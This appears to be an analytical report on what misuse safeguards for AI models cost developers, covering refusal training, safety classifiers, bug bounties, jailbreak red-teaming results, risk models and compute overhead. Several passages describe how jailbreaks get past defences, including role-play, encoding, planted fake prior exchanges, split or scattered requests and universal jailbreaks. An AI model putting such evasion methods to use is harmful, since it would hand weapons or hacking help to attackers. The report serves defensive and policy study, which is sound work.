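# The engineering cost of defending AI models against misuse, and its effect on competition between developers

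## What are misuse defences, and what counts as their cost?

A misuse defence, or safeguard, is any measure that stops a person from getting dangerous help from an AI model. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use several safeguards on the models they sell, because a model that can help a chemist or a network engineer can also help someone make a nerve agent or shut down a hospital's computers. Safeguards take staff and computing to build and run. They also block some harmless requests, and they can delay a product or put customers off. Developers differ in how much of this they take on, which raises the question of whether those that take on more fall behind, and whether common rules could change that. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describe its own products.

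Two kinds of misuse get most of the attention. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which could kill many people. The other is help with cyberattacks, from writing ransomware to sabotaging power grid controls. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) name biological weapons and offensive hacking as the areas developers have worked hardest to defend. They infer that a model with weak defences there is probably weak against other misuse too.

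Both fields are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful purposes. Research on pathogens underlies vaccines but could also help someone make a germ more dangerous. Even specialists disagree about where harm begins. Timm and colleagues had two experts rate each of 180 technical test requests, and the raters agreed less in chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial and educational ones.

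For its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes. It prohibits work such as writing ransomware, where attackers gain far more than defenders. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission), which security professionals do every day, because it cannot yet tell well enough who has permission. It blocks a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly reachable systems, and intends to allow benign work such as debugging. What Anthropic treats as dangerous also depends partly on what rival models can already do. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and is more relaxed about flaws that they can.

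### The layers of defence

Developers stack several defences because each has gaps, which security engineers call defence in depth. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the layers that its members use or study. Some act before any request arrives. A developer can remove weapons material from the training data, but a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and removing all dual-use science would make the model much less useful to doctors and biologists. The remaining layers deal with the request itself.

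The first defences are account and access checks, which determine who may use a model and which version they get. A developer can verify identities, release a model to a few partners before the public, or run a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and that only a small number of partners may use it, for defensive security work. Access checks stop people whom the developer can identify as a risk, but not a vetted user who later decides to misuse the model or an intruder who takes over a vetted user's account. They can also be too imprecise to enforce a government's restrictions. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality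 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July.

The next layer is training the model itself to refuse. After the main training, developers train the model further on examples of refusing dangerous requests, and reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. This works against plainly worded requests and needs no second system. When Timm and colleagues sent the models their chemistry and explosives requests undisguised, the models refused almost all of them. But refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so the same request can succeed when the user rewords it, breaks it into steps or hides it in another context. If a developer lets customers retrain a model on their own data, a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals. Developers patch these weaknesses as they appear, but the patches risk making the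 model refuse ordinary medical questions too.

Because users can talk a model out of refusing, developers place classifiers around it. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It can check the answer while the model is still writing it, so a request that looked innocent may still trip the check once dangerous content appears. The Frontier Model Forum compares three types:

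- A general language model with an instruction to label text as harmful or harmless. Developers can set this up quickly, but it adds the most computing and delay.
- A classifier that the developer trains for the task, from examples sorted under written rules. It takes longer to build and often costs less to run.
- A linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the main model's own internal activity. It needs no second model, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the main one.

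Classifiers also miss some misuse. A user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps or spread it across several accounts, and Timm and colleagues warn that encoded or indirect wording often gets past filters that read only text. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse it or send it to a less capable model, called a fallback. For example, Fable 5's blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

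Finally, developers keep logs and search them later for patterns that no single message reveals. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and customers may object to strangers reading their messages. Log review cannot undo an answer already sent, but it can show the developer what a classifier misses and which accounts it should close. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the company's reason for keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

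### Why robustness costs more than ordinary refusal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its defences. A model can refuse well in ordinary use and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under standard use, but that safety fell for every model tested when testers tried jailbreaks. Robustness depends on a model's worst-case behaviour rather than its average over ordinary requests, because an attacker can choose the prompt.

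Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. One technique wraps the request in a role-play, another encodes the text, and another plants a fake earlier exchange in which the model has already complied. Valid combinations of the 67 produce more than 100 million distinct attacks. That count excludes adaptive methods, in which a program revises its attack after each failure.

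Suppose a defence stopped 99.9% of those combinations. About 100,000 would still work. An attacker who tried 1,000 combinations at random would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one that works.

Many such finds would be of little use because each unlocks only one narrow answer. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because it is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a field. An attacker needs help with every step of a multi-step attack, and a broad technique is more likely to cover them all. Studies define "most" differently, so "no universal jailbreak found" can mean different things in two reports. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 54 of the 72 test requests in a field (75%). Anthropic's definition, a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", sets no percentage.

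Developers pay for or invite attempts to break their own defences so that they can find the gaps before attackers do. This practice is called red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers give these testers at least as much access as a real attacker would have, so that their risk estimates err on the side of caution. Anthropic says that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's test in July also found none, but it used fixed rather than adaptive attacks.

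Anthropic still expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and suspects that no developer can achieve perfect resistance today. It aims to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to find, and shut down successful attacks quickly. Monitoring affects the calculation above, because an attacker who keeps losing accounts may never reach 1,000 tries. But monitoring needs its own staff, logs and computing, and a developer content with ordinary refusal can skip most of it.

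### Six kinds of cost

The costs of this work fall into six groups.

1. Development work is the staff and time that go into building and testing a defence before release. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers on its safeguards. It did not say how many that made.
2. Computing is the cost of running the defences. Classifiers have to check a stream of messages, so the bill grows with use, and customers may wait longer for answers.
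3. False refusals are harmless requests that a defence blocks or sends to a weaker model. Developers cause some of them on purpose, by blocking a band of probably harmless requests (a safety margin) so that fewer harmful ones slip through.
4. Customer privacy and friction covers identity checks, stored conversations and human reviewers. Anthropic wrote that its 30-day retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers", again without a figure.
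5. Delayed or restricted release means the sales that a developer forgoes while it tests a model, or while only vetted partners may use it.
6. Upkeep is everything after launch: answering new attacks, retraining classifiers and probes, and watching for reports of jailbreaks.

A developer can often reduce one of these costs by increasing another, so a low figure in one group is weak evidence that a defence's overall cost is low. A smaller classifier uses less computing power but may make more mistakes. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so programmers bear part of the cost of the fix.

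The shutdown in June is harder to classify. The government ordered it after learning of the Amazon report, so it resulted from a suspected gap in the defences. A developer with weaker defences and an equally capable model could have received the same order. The shutdown is therefore weak evidence of what strong defences cost, though it shows how much a reported gap can cost a developer.

No developer appears to publish a full budget for its misuse defences, though Anthropic comes closest. Wang and Soni (2026), in the Reuters report *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that the company's draft prospectus called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" but did not disclose its spending on safety research. Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety in one sample week in July. That figure covers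 all safety work, not just misuse defences, and because it is a share of research computing, it leaves out the cost of running classifiers for customers. Even with better accounts, the cost of misuse defences would be hard to separate from other safety spending, because developers can use some of the same tools to detect both misuse by people and models acting against their instructions.

### Four meanings of competitiveness

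A developer can fall behind on price and margin, product quality, or speed to market. It can also fall behind as part of a national industry that is losing to another country's. The six costs affect these to different degrees.

Computing costs affect price and margin most directly because they rise with every request. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The share of that spending that went to misuse defences is unknown. By contrast, much of the work of developing and maintaining a classifier is the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it is a greater burden for a small developer. Falling prices make it harder for developers to pass any of these costs on to customers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO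 faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut its Claude Opus prices by 20% in September, after a fivefold price cut by OpenAI in July.

False refusals and friction affect product quality. A programmer whose debugging request is sent to an older model gets a worse product than the one they chose, and a firm with confidential data may not accept having it stored for 30 days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi lists Fable 5's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. He also lists unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI, and does not separate their effects.

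Speed matters because new models earn most of the money. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last reported quarter came from models less than six months old. Delaying or restricting a release cuts into that period, and so does development work that holds up the launch. A delay costs more if a rival launches in the meantime, since customers may otherwise keep paying for the older model. In its share-sale filing, quoted by Yeni Şafak, Anthropic told investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals with fewer safety constraints. The warning covers safety measures in general and is not based on any measurement, and companies preparing to sell shares routinely list every risk they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also admitted the opposite risk in the filing, that new models could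 develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

National position is the standing of one country's developers against those abroad. If defences raise prices or false refusals equally for every American developer, their ranking among themselves need not change, but a foreign seller could still benefit. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, though it is unclear from the prices alone whether lighter defences explain any of the difference. Restricted release affects national position most directly, and can help or harm that position. The order of June 2026 was meant to deny foreign nationals access to two American models on national security grounds, but it also kept Fable 5 from American customers for more than two weeks.

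## How much work does it take to build a robust defence and keep it working?

The fullest public account of this work concerns Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers that Anthropic puts around its Claude models. In two technical papers, one from early 2025 and one from January 2026, the company's researchers explained how they build a classifier, how long paid attackers took to break each version, and what they changed afterwards. Anthropic designed and scored these tests itself. Independent measurements, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), are much less detailed.

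### From written rules to a working classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons prohibit help with obtaining, making or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list of permitted topics is much longer and includes school laboratory work, cleaning products and fireworks. The researchers consider this list essential because the classifier blocks too much harmless chemistry without it.

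The team then uses the rules to generate training examples for the classifier. A version of Claude that never received refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model receives descriptions of known attack methods and invents new attacks. The team also adds many ordinary, harmless conversations from contractors.

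This saves most of the manual labelling, and the team can cover a new danger by writing new rules. The team still has to check what the models produce, because even a model without refusal training sometimes refuses or goes off topic, and such answers spoil the training data. Sharma and colleagues also warn that poor machine-made attacks can make a classifier worse, so they recommend confirming that each one works on an unprotected model before using it.

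Training has a complication of its own. Anthropic wants the classifier to stop a dangerous answer while the main model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label, which applies to the whole answer. The researchers therefore train the classifier to predict, after every token (a word or part of a word), whether the finished answer will be harmful. The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so in use the highest score so far is what matters. Training on the highest score from the start can be unstable, so the team blends it in gradually. If s_t is the score after token t, the prediction at that point is

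(1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

where ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. In a check on about 10,000 attacks, the system missed 3.3% outright and stopped another 1.2% too late, after harmful content had already appeared.

The last step before testing is to set the score at which the system blocks a question or answer. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the question and answer classifiers, and kept the one that caught the most attacks without exceeding preset limits on false refusals. On one public collection of real chatbot conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. A developer that sets looser limits can report a more robust system without improving the classifiers, so a robustness figure means little without the false refusal rate.

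With thresholds set this way, the protected model refused over 95% of attacks in styles that the team had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. More training data and larger classifiers both improved the results. However, these were automated tests on a fixed set of attacks, and a person who studies the system can invent new ones.

### Paying people to break it

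Anthropic tested its first prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes offering outsiders prizes for finding security flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to find a single technique that made the model answer ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The top prize was $15,000.

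None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants said they had worked. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, though Anthropic usually cites "over 3,000". Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per hour at the central estimate, not counting the cost of the staff who ran the programme and reviewed the reports. Prize programmes are cheap for the developer because most participants win little or nothing.

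The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far from a usable product. The test showed that a very strict classifier could withstand this much effort, but it is weaker evidence that a classifier customers would accept could do the same.

A public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people got past at least one question and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a technique that Anthropic judged a borderline case. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

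Anthropic argued that real attackers would have a harder time. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have patched them. Both points are fair, but a real attacker also has longer than a week. The universal jailbreak appeared after fewer hours than the prototype had withstood, so going a few thousand hours without one gives limited assurance about the next few thousand.

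The second paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), covers four successive systems. The researchers again invited outsiders to attack the systems, and raised the top prize to between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. They counted a technique as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

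| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four universal ones |
| Its successor | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one universal one |
| Intermediate, cheaper version | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

The four universal jailbreaks on the older system, and the one on its successor, got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard. The people who found them reported their own hours. On the intermediate version, no prize-seeker found a technique that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent an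 estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

These figures suggest that the defences improved, but they do not show by how much. The 100-hour figure depends on a single find, and so does the final version's rate of serious gaps per attempt, which was about a quarter of the older system's. If the final version had been no better than the older system, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 finds on average, and one or none about 12% of the time (assuming independent finds). The researchers also changed the prizes and replaced half of the questions partway through, and the systems protected different Claude models. Prize programmes can also miss problems, as happened with the intermediate version, where more skilled attackers found something that the programme had not.

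On the other hand, the hours spent on a jailbreak can understate the attacker's difficulty, because some jailbreaks make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two techniques that hide a request in scattered pieces and disguise the answer. The model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker using either would get many more wrong instructions, and a novice might not notice the errors.

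### What outside testers have measured

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attack models from several developers and record how long they need. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. It also says the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

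The improvement is uneven within a single model. Davies reports that on one model, biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Developers have concentrated their work on a few fields, so the time needed to unlock biological misuse is a poor guide to how well the same model resists other harmful requests.

More recent figures cover cyberattacks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Neither the pre-launch testing that Anthropic arranged for Claude Fable 5 nor FAR.AI's test in July found a universal jailbreak, though CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not say whether the pre-launch testing had found partial ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that an attacker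 using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

AISI's hours are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. AISI's testers are specialists with their own tools, while Anthropic's prize programmes drew a mixture of professionals and newcomers. The tests also use different questions and cut-offs. A defence that takes AISI seven hours to break could therefore be stronger than one that takes a newcomer 27 hours.

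Expert hours may also become a poorer measure of robustness as attackers automate the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, computing time can replace days of specialist work. Developers can use the same tools to find gaps before attackers do, but they then have more to fix.

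### Staff and calendar time

Anthropic has not published a headcount for its misuse defences, but the author lists of the two papers give a rough idea. The 2025 paper has more than 40 authors, a few of them from outside the company. The 2026 paper has 29, and its statement of contributions places 15 of them under infrastructure and monitoring. These 15 connected the classifiers to the systems that serve customers and monitored them on real traffic. Only two people did the in-house red-teaming. Judging by this list, fitting a classifier into a live product takes at least as many people as inventing it.

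An author list does not show how long each person worked. But if the 29 people listed had averaged just three months each, they would have spent about seven person-years, which would cost much more than all the prize money. Reported prizes and red-teaming hours therefore account for only a small part of the development cost.

Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff before Fable 5's launch by moving people from other teams, so its payroll need not have grown. The company gave up whatever those researchers and engineers would otherwise have built, and this loss would not appear in any safety budget. A company with fewer spare engineers would have had to delay its launch or accept a weaker defence.

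When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It then shortened the wait by launching Fable 5 with deliberately broad blocks. The company estimates in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". A developer can therefore spend less time on development before a launch if it accepts more false refusals afterwards.

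Building a robust defence takes work across more than one launch. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI attributes the strongest defences it tested, those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to more than a year of steady investment. FAR.AI was judging from outside and gave no staffing figures, but Anthropic's dates fit the estimate. Anthropic announced its first classifiers in February 2025 and began testing the final system from its second paper on real traffic in December. The larger cyber effort for Fable 5 came later. A developer starting now could be quicker because it can read how others did it.

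AISI also thinks differences in robustness usually come down to how much effort and resource a company has put into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Davies compared models' general capability with their resistance to jailbreaks and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). If this holds, a developer cannot count on its next model being harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable, and has to put separate work into the defence.

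Comparable staffing figures from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are hard to find. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a process that would need several groups of people, but gives no figures for staff or hours. It recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defence, so that the two do not share blind spots. It also suggests giving the red team advantages a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the extra time an attacker might spend.

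### Upkeep

A classifier starts to become less effective as soon as attackers can study it. Anthropic's first classifiers read the user's question and the model's answer separately, and attackers learned to make each look harmless on its own. The team redesigned the system so that one classifier reads the answer together with the question, though retraining on more examples might have caught some of these attacks. Anthropic tried the new design on real traffic less than a year after announcing the first.

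OpenAI has been through a similar cycle. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of testing, OpenAI added further detection systems to GPT-5.6, as CybersecAsia reported in July 2026. By early August, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

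Some gaps in a defence come from bugs in the software around the classifier. During the prototype test, a programming error let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found more bugs like this and concluded that developers must test the whole system. Since any change to the software that serves customers can introduce such a bug, testing has to continue for as long as the product is on sale.

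New fields and new models add more work. Anthropic wrote separate rules for chemical weapons and for CBRN weapons overall, and cyberattacks needed their own classifiers. Revising the rules is also slow. Anthropic spent several weeks in the summer of 2026 rewriting, retraining and checking its biology classifier. The company can work faster under pressure. When a government order took Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic produced a new cyber classifier within 18 days.

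Developers also need a way to hear about jailbreaks that outsiders find. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, not counting the staff who fix the problems. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to decide which reports are urgent. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

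Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, compared how the large developers receive jailbreak reports. Both have submitted jailbreaks to developers and want the system changed, so they are not neutral, but their comparison is the most detailed available. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties for CBRN jailbreaks, in which accepted participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and the company grades the reports itself. Anyone can also report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing such an agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

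Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. xAI directs reports about model behaviour to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that a reporting programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

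Each side is right about part of the work. Anthropic responded to the June report with a new classifier in under three weeks, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The weakness in its first classifiers required a redesign, which is consistent with Google's argument. But even if every fix took a year, a developer would still need the reports to know what to fix. A company that does not collect them avoids the work of reading and grading them, but probably learns of gaps in its defences later.

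Non-disclosure agreements also limit how much testing a developer gets for its money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite criticism of OpenAI's biology bounty on the forum Hacker News, including from a potential participant who found the agreement too demanding. The agreements prevent criminals from getting hold of working jailbreaks before the developer has fixed them. But Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, so outsiders cannot easily check how often its defences fail or how quickly it repairs them.

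### How much robustness is enough?

Any defence may eventually fail, so a developer needs some way to decide when to stop adding to it. The time red-teamers take to break the defence is not enough to decide this, because a jailbreak that takes 27 hours might be harmless if the attacker gains little from it, but disastrous if it leads to a weapon.

Sharma and colleagues made a simple attempt to connect the two by imagining a weapons project with many steps, all of which must succeed. They assumed that an unprotected model gives a 95% chance of success at each step. Based on their best red-teamer's results, they assumed that an attacker facing the classifiers would get a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed answer the other 40%. They assumed a 50% chance of success with a half-detailed answer. The average chance per step is then 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the project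 falls from about 8% to about 0.0002%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. The researchers acknowledge that real people can notice an error and ask again. If they can retry, a defence that occasionally spoils an answer mostly just slows the attacker down.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build their method around that time in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

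The developer first has experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. A paid red team then tries to get these requests answered despite the defences, and the developer records how many each member has completed after each hour of work. Testers can continue after a ban, but the developer adds the time a real user would lose in getting a new account, which a separate team measures. The result is a curve, E(r), of the hours needed to get r requests past the defences.

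Next, the developer estimates what the extra hours do to the risk. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year and D is the damage from one success. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Defences change p(t). If a person makes Q requests per day, then r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. With defences, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r), so

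p_defended(r/Q + E(r)) = p_undefended(r/Q).

The developer calculates R with the defended model available and again with no AI model. The difference is the risk the model adds, and the developer may release the model only if that risk is below the limit.

Suppose, for example, that a plot needs 200 answers and the plotter can use ten a day. With an unprotected model, the plot would take 20 days. A universal jailbreak that takes 27 hours to find adds between three and four eight-hour days, for a total of about 23. One that takes 100 hours brings the total to about 33 days. If no universal jailbreak exists and each answer needs two hours of fresh effort, the total is 70 days. The reduction in risk depends on how many people would persist for 20 days but give up before 33 or 70. A novice would probably need longer than a paid red-teamer to find the same jailbreak, so the red team's hours probably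 understate the delay.

The example also shows why a developer would pay to keep universal jailbreaks from spreading. If somebody posts one online, E(r) falls to almost nothing for everyone. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer keeps its red team at work after launch, retrains on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the defences or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month was enough time to respond.

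Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist, with few real cases to learn from. Cautious estimates are safer, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution could burden companies for little benefit. Google DeepMind also says in its document that relating the difficulty of a jailbreak to overall risk needs more research.

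The one-month allowance also works only if the harm is slow. A novice trying to make a biological weapon might need months of help, but Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle attacks that need only a few requests. Some cyberattacks could be in that group. Axios reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a known flaw in the core of Windows. An attacker would still have to find and break into a target, but to prevent harm this fast, a developer would have to stop the jailbreak before its first use or catch it within hours.

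## How much computing do the defences use?

A safety classifier adds computing to every request, because it has to read each message to tell whether the message is dangerous. The computing it uses per token depends mainly on its size. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a classifier as capable as the main model could therefore double the cost of serving customers.

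Anthropic has described four designs that use less computing, and by its own figures the last needs about a thirtieth as much as the first. The figures cover only the classifiers that block CBRN requests, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. Although outsiders can test a company's models by attacking them, they cannot see how much computing the company uses.

### Separate classifiers for questions and answers

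The system in the 2025 paper guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the answer. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. Sharma and colleagues reported a compute overhead of 23.7%, meaning the classifiers increased the compute used for inference by that much.

They did not measure this on running machines. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output, and applied Anthropic's list prices. The calculation is easy to reproduce. Anthropic charged $0.80 per million tokens for text that Haiku reads and $4 for text that it writes. The prices for Sonnet were $3 and $15, according to a comparison by the programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*. The input classifier writes one token as its verdict, and the output classifier writes none. For an average exchange:

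- main model: 19,323 × $3/million + 607 × $15/million = $0.0671
- classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80/million + 1 × $4/million = $0.0159

The second figure is 23.8% of the first, which differs from the paper's 23.7% only because of rounding. About 97% of the classifiers' computing goes to processing the user's side of the conversation.

The percentage overhead depends on which model the classifiers guard. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The same exchange would have cost $0.335 on Opus, and the same two classifiers would have added only 4.8%. List prices reflect computing only roughly, because they include a profit margin that may differ between models. Still, a developer can truthfully report a much lower overhead by quoting the figure for its most expensive model.

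### One classifier for the whole exchange

The exchange classifier, which Anthropic built after attackers got round the first design, reads the user's message. It then checks the answer in batches as the main model writes it, using the message as context. The system stores its earlier work on the message, so it does not reprocess the message for every batch.

Testers found fewer serious gaps in this design, but it used 50% more computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues attribute the increase to reading the answers with a Haiku-sized model, where the older system used a smaller one. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 estimate that answers made up only 3% of the text, because using a larger model on so little text would barely change the total. Either answers had become much longer relative to questions, or the team had changed how it measured computing.

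The table compares all four designs. In the computing column, 100 is the overhead of the older system, not the computing used to run the main model. A "serious gap" is what the researchers call a high-risk vulnerability. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the older system's overhead was the 23.7% from the 2025 paper.

| System | Relative computing | Serious gaps per 1,000 red-team queries | Implied overhead on the main model |
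|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 35.6% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 6.6% |
| Cascade that begins with a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.8% |

The gap rates rest on very few finds, but nothing in them indicates that Anthropic paid for the cheaper designs with weaker protection.

### Checking most traffic cheaply

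A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on the exchanges that the cheap one flags. A flag from the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without customers noticing. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on all traffic, and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on, then

total cost = c₁ + f × c₂.

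In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much computing as the second would on the same traffic, and it passed on about 10% of that traffic. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computing needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, which is the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

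A cut to 43% is a little over a twofold reduction, but the figure in the table fell more than fivefold, from 150 to 27.8. The rest came from newer models and better software. The researchers attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone. (The two reductions multiply to nearly sevenfold, so at least one of the rounded inputs must be somewhat off.) More than half of the improvement at this step therefore came from ordinary engineering progress, which a developer can get without adopting a cascade.

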